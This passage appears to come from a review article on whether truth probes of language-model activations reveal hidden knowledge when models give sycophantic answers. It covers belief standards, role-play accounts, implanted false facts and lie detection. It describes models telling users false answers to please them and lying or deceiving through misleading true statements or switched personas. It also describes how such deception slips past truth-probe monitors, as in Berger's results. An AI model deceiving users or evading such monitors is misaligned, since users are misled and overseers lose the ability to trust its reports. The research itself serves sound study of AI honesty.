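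In the same study, the researchers also took questions on which a model had given in under all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and let it answer again with the user's claim still in the prompt. On maths problems, 79.2% of the answers became correct, so the answer depends on the written reasoning. It may depend only on the conclusion of that reasoning, though, since *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given finished reasoning tend to repeat the stated answer without working through the steps.

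On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, the same repair worked only 31.4% of the time. In the other 68.6% of cases, the model didn't return to the correct answer even though it had its own correct reasoning available.

### Larger reasoning models

A search of work up to late 2026 found no study that reads the correct answer from a large reasoning model's activations while a user argues for a wrong one. The studies above that examine activations under user pressure use models with at most 9 billion parameters.

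The closest work on large models does not study how they tailor answers to a user. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) to predict the model's eventual answer. On fairly easy questions from MMLU, the probes could often do so near the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved gradually. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters also often kept reasoning after they had internally settled on an answer.

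Linear probes on single tokens failed in the large models, but Boppana and colleagues succeeded with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and combine the tokens' activations. A failed single-token probe is therefore weak evidence that a large reasoning model no longer represents the truth.

Their probes, however, predict the model's own answer. In the teacher's conversation, they might show when the model settled on Sydney but not whether it still represented Canberra. Both large models are open-weight, so researchers could train attention probes on conversations in which the correct answer, the user's answer and the model's answer differ.

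## Does readable truth amount to knowledge?

Suppose a probe reads "Canberra" from a model's activations while the model is telling the geography teacher "Sydney". It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the capital and says otherwise. Getting there takes four steps:

1. The probe recovers the correct answer during the conversation.
2. It does so by detecting whether a statement is true, not some other property that accompanies truth in its data.
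3. The model uses what the probe detects in the way that a person uses a belief.
4. The model gives "Sydney" as its answer while still holding the contrary belief.

Any of these steps can fail while the earlier ones hold. The activations may contain the truth in a form that later layers never use. Or the network may use it for some purposes but not others, and then it's unclear whether "the model" believes anything about the capital. Most of the probing experiments address only the first two steps.

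### Properties that accompany truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether two early kinds of probe detect truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and added "not" to some of the test sentences. At three late layers, probes trained on other topics labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. When they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

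The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did no better on simple sentences, because a probe that only detects whether a sentence contains "not" also satisfies its consistency requirement. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%.

Bürger and colleagues later found a direction that handles negation, but the philosophers' argument doesn't depend on the earlier failure to do so. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and such sentences also tend to be easy to verify online, commonly believed and socially acceptable to assert. Better training data can separate truth from some of these properties but not all. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists text probability and writing style among the properties that probes have turned out to track.

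The philosophers' list also includes the property of being believed by a particular person, which matters most when a model tailors its answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight published probes, and many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A probe that works only when the prompts differ may just be detecting the prompt.

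Even a perfectly accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster gets every prediction right by reversing the uncle's advice, but those predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't invest according to them. A probe could likewise reverse a sycophantic model's answers.

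### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts with talk about whether it is raining, rather than about monetary policy. In the running example, the probe should do well on plain questions about capitals, as many probes do. Its reading of "Canberra" in the teacher's conversation shouldn't count as further evidence of accuracy, because it is disputed whether the model still has a true belief at that point.

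Coherence means that a probe's readings are consistent with one another. While the model is answering the teacher, the probe should score "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, and both "Canberra is not the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" as false. The scores should stay the same when the statements are reworded, and the consistency should extend to compound statements such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is on the coast". A probe that scored both cities as the capital might be detecting each city's association with the word "capital" rather than a belief. Studies of sycophancy mostly score one answer at a time, so they would not detect such inconsistencies.

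The uniformity standard requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein specify that a direction counts as two methods if it flips from one subject to another. By the same reasoning, a probe would fail if it classified plain facts correctly but gave reversed results once the teacher had spoken, even if a researcher who knew about the flip could recover Canberra every time. A good result would be a probe trained on arithmetic, chemistry and cities that still ranked Canberra above Sydney in the teacher's conversation without retraining. The standard is partly practical, since a representation we can't find in new cases isn't useful, and better tools could make it easier to meet. But a probe trained on many kinds of conversation might also pass by combining unrelated directions.

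Use is the hardest standard to test. In the philosophers' example, a model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If pushing that representation towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, the model was using it. A researcher could do the same with "Canberra is the capital" and ask the model where to take a school group to see the national parliament. The reply to the teacher is a worse test. A model that aimed to mislead would also need the truth, so we can't predict how the answer should change.

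Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also stay fairly stable over a conversation. If stability is required, Gemma's reversal after the chakra conversation is evidence that the probe hadn't found a belief. Otherwise, the reversal could be an ordinary change of belief.

### How a probe and an answer can disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied why probes sometimes answer questions better than the models they read. They compared probes with direct answers from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-option questions. They call it confabulation when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and heterogeneity when the probe does better on some questions and the model on others. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They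 note that even this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for believing one thing and choosing to say another.

On SciQ, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time when asked directly, and the probe 88.6%. Liu and colleagues then combined the two:

p(combined) = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(model's answer)

They chose the weight λ on separate questions. For example, if the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.3, a λ of 0.5 produces 0.6. The combination was right 90.5% of the time. The probe and the model's output seem to draw on partly different information, because adding the output shouldn't have helped if the probe had simply been reading a truth that the output concealed.

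Confident disagreements were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's direct answers there were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, so the prompt may have failed to get the model to do the task. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the results. The probes also had an unfair advantage because they had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models had none. When the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on the third set.

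Studies of sycophancy avoid some of these problems by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, but confabulation is still possible. If the probe gives Canberra a probability of 0.55 while the model gives Sydney 0.95, an accuracy score counts the probe as right, even though the activations favor the truth only weakly. Such cases may be common among the answers that change. Ying and colleagues found that Llama switched less often when it had been confident. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi, 2026) tested four models on 12 health claims. None shifted much on clearly false claims, and in the two open-weight models, the size of the shift was associated with measures of internal uncertainty. A study claiming hidden knowledge should therefore report how confident its probe was on the questions where the model switched to the user's answer.

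### Three readings of the same activations

If the probe is confident and every standard except use is met, at least three accounts still fit. In the first, the model has stored the answer, Canberra, but something keeps it out of the reply. This is what people ordinarily mean by "knows but says otherwise", and Pandey's account, in which the model registers an error but overrides it, is one version.

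On another account, the network contains several signals, such as one for geography, one for what the user thinks and one for how conversations like this usually continue. They jointly determine the output, and none of them is *the* belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some evidence against this for strong models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, and made 16 different requests about every case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula is

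log [P(yes) / P(no)] = a + b · log [z / (1 − z)]

where a and b are fixed for each type of request. After inferring z from some of the responses, Smolin and Wilder could predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of responses in the right order, and allowing a second hidden number didn't detectably help. Less capable models were much harder to predict. No user was pressing a wrong answer in these tests, and most probing studies use fairly weak models, so the competing-signals account remains plausible for them.

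The third account, from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who continues whatever character the conversation so far suggests. On this view, "Sydney" is what a certain kind of assistant would tell a confident geography teacher, and the model itself believes neither "Sydney" nor "Canberra". The paper illustrates this lack of commitment with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object never settles on one, so if the user regenerates the final reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

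Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann objected to an earlier version of this view, which held that a system that only predicts text can't be tracking truth. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a network might represent what is true because this helps it predict text, though experiments are needed to show whether it does. The two views are less opposed than they seem, since a network could store facts accurately and use them to play many different characters.

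Shanahan and colleagues suggest how to distinguish different kinds of falsehood in role-play. If a chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary when the user regenerates them, whereas they will stay the same if it is playing an honest character with wrong information. A character who deceives deliberately will also give one listener the same answers, but will change them depending on what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

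This test can't distinguish deceit from deference. A model that always tells the teacher "Sydney" and everyone else "Canberra" would look like a deliberate deceiver, but a character who simply defers to teachers would give the same answers. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about models without post-training, and they say it's unclear how far the account holds for models with it.

### What each reading predicts

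One way to choose between these accounts is to delete the teacher's message, leave the model's reply of "Sydney" in the transcript, and ask again. Starting a new conversation without the teacher wouldn't help, because the model already answers "Canberra" there. The other two tests are to challenge the answer and to ask a question that depends on it.

| Test | A stored answer, suppressed | Competing signals | A role |
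|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the teacher's message | Canberra returns | Canberra becomes more likely, depending on what else the prompt contains | Depends on the character that the remaining text suggests |
| Challenge the answer | The model gives up Sydney, but wouldn't give up a true answer | Both true and false answers shift with the wording of the challenge | The answer changes if the challenge calls for a different character |
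| Ask something that depends on the capital | The model uses Canberra | Some questions bring out Canberra and others Sydney | The model uses Sydney while the role lasts |

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests like the last two to measure how deeply a model believes a false fact. They tried to instill 24 falsehoods in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. One method was to use a persuasive system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote. Another was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that were consistent with the falsehood.

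To see whether the falsehood carried over to other tasks, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model mostly followed the falsehood after either prompting or fine-tuning, unless it was blatant, like a new law of gravity. The prompted model often gave the falsehood up when told to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", or when another model argued against the claim for four turns, but the fine-tuned model usually kept it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that additional training on facts supplied in the prompt helps only partly, because the resulting beliefs still don't withstand pushback over several turns.

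Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model "knows" the statements are false. But its behaviour in the other tasks doesn't fit well with a suppressed answer. A model that was only withholding 350 °F in conversation should have used it in the oven code. Role-play fits better, since the model acted on the falsehood consistently until it received a different instruction. In the challenge, the model also read that it had recently learned something false. A model that had accepted the claim because of a prompt would have good reason to drop it at that point, so dropping it doesn't prove that the model had disbelieved it all along.

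Their probe results are another reason not to read beliefs directly from activations. A standard truth probe rated most of the prompted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, although the model abandoned those falsehoods under pressure. In a smaller model, the researchers trained a stricter probe on a mixture of implanted and ordinary facts, and it could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods. They caution that this doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves them, because it might represent implanted facts differently for unrelated reasons.

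A researcher could easily write a version for the geography teacher. After the model replies "Sydney", the researcher could ask it to plan a school visit to the national parliament, say whether that parliament is on the coast, and estimate what share of Australians live in the capital. The estimate should be about 2% if the model treats Canberra as the capital and about 20% if it treats Sydney as the capital. A single sentence from a user is much weaker than the prompts Slocum and colleagues used, so the falsehood may affect the model's other answers less.

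### False statements, lies and deception

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whatever happens inside the network. To lie, a speaker must also believe the statement is false, and some definitions require an intention to deceive. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) leaves intention out of its definition and notes that the term isn't clearly defined for language models. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) goes further and studies "lies" that researchers, not a model, wrote in advance.

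Whether a false answer is a lie also depends on when the model must believe the contrary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. Without the condition about instructions, nearly every sycophantic answer would count as a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require the model to believe the contrary in the same context as the false statement. A correct answer to the plain prompt doesn't establish that belief, since the teacher's message may have changed what the model represents as true.

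Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying that a model believes the opposite of its answer is circular, because doing so already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore only study lies that are detectable somewhere. To work around this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning reveals what they conceal in their replies. One of these models assumes that the user is female. It uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences about a trip to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

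For Canberra, evidence of a suppressed answer would be the model using it in one task and denying it in another, with reasoning that connects the two. Even then, detecting the lie from activations may be hard. On these models, two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lies.

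Deception is broader than lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) starts from the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. A true statement can do this. In an American perjury case, an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. His answer was true but wrongly implied that he had never had one himself. A model could likewise tell the teacher that the Australian prime minister has an official residence in Sydney. Because that statement is also true, a truth probe would not detect the deception.

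Berger tested whether small models can do this, using 97 questions with three possible replies: an honest one, a lie and a misleading truth. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times. Mistral-7B managed only 22, fewer than it would have by guessing. Berger then trained truth probes on single statements or on short dialogues and counted how often they flagged each kind of reply:

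| Model | Lies (statements → dialogues) | Misleading truths | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 84% | 54% → 74% | 23% → 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84% → 80% | 47% → 64% | 18% → 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% → 65% | 57% → 82% | 28% → 19% |

Probes trained on statements detected lies significantly better than misleading truths, which is Berger's main point. But they also flagged misleading truths at least twice as often as honest replies, and a probe that responded only to falsity should treat the two alike. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may partly detect deceptiveness. They may also detect replies that don't answer the question, since one misleading truth responds to a question about what hippos eat with a remark about African predators.

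### Tailoring without intent

The prompt in Berger's experiment told the models to deceive. The teacher's prompt didn't, and a model could falsely answer "Sydney" for any of three reasons without trying to affect what the teacher believes. Training may have rewarded agreeable replies, so the model agrees by habit whenever a user states an opinion. Attention heads may carry the user's answer to the last-token position, as Chen and colleagues found, without the network representing how the reply will affect the user. Or the model may treat the teacher's claim as evidence and answer with its revised best estimate.

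Berger mentions a weaker definition of deception that doesn't refer to the system's own intentions or beliefs. Under it, a system deceives if its behaviour causes false beliefs, or allows them to continue, and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. The teacher already believed the answer was Sydney, so the reply could satisfy the first part by leaving that belief in place. Establishing the second part would take evidence that the model replies as it does because of what the teacher ends up believing. If training rewarded the model for being agreeable, the false belief is only a by-product.

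Finding that no character the model plays is lying wouldn't rule out deception. *The Geometry of Lies* cites a suggestion that a model could deceive by switching to an ignorant persona, even though "no persona is ever lying". The ignorant character would sincerely say "Sydney", and any deception would come from the choice of character. Researchers could test for this by varying what the model stands to gain from the user's false belief while keeping the user's identity and opinion the same. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim had about the same influence when the user wouldn't see the answer, which is some evidence against an aim to influence the user.
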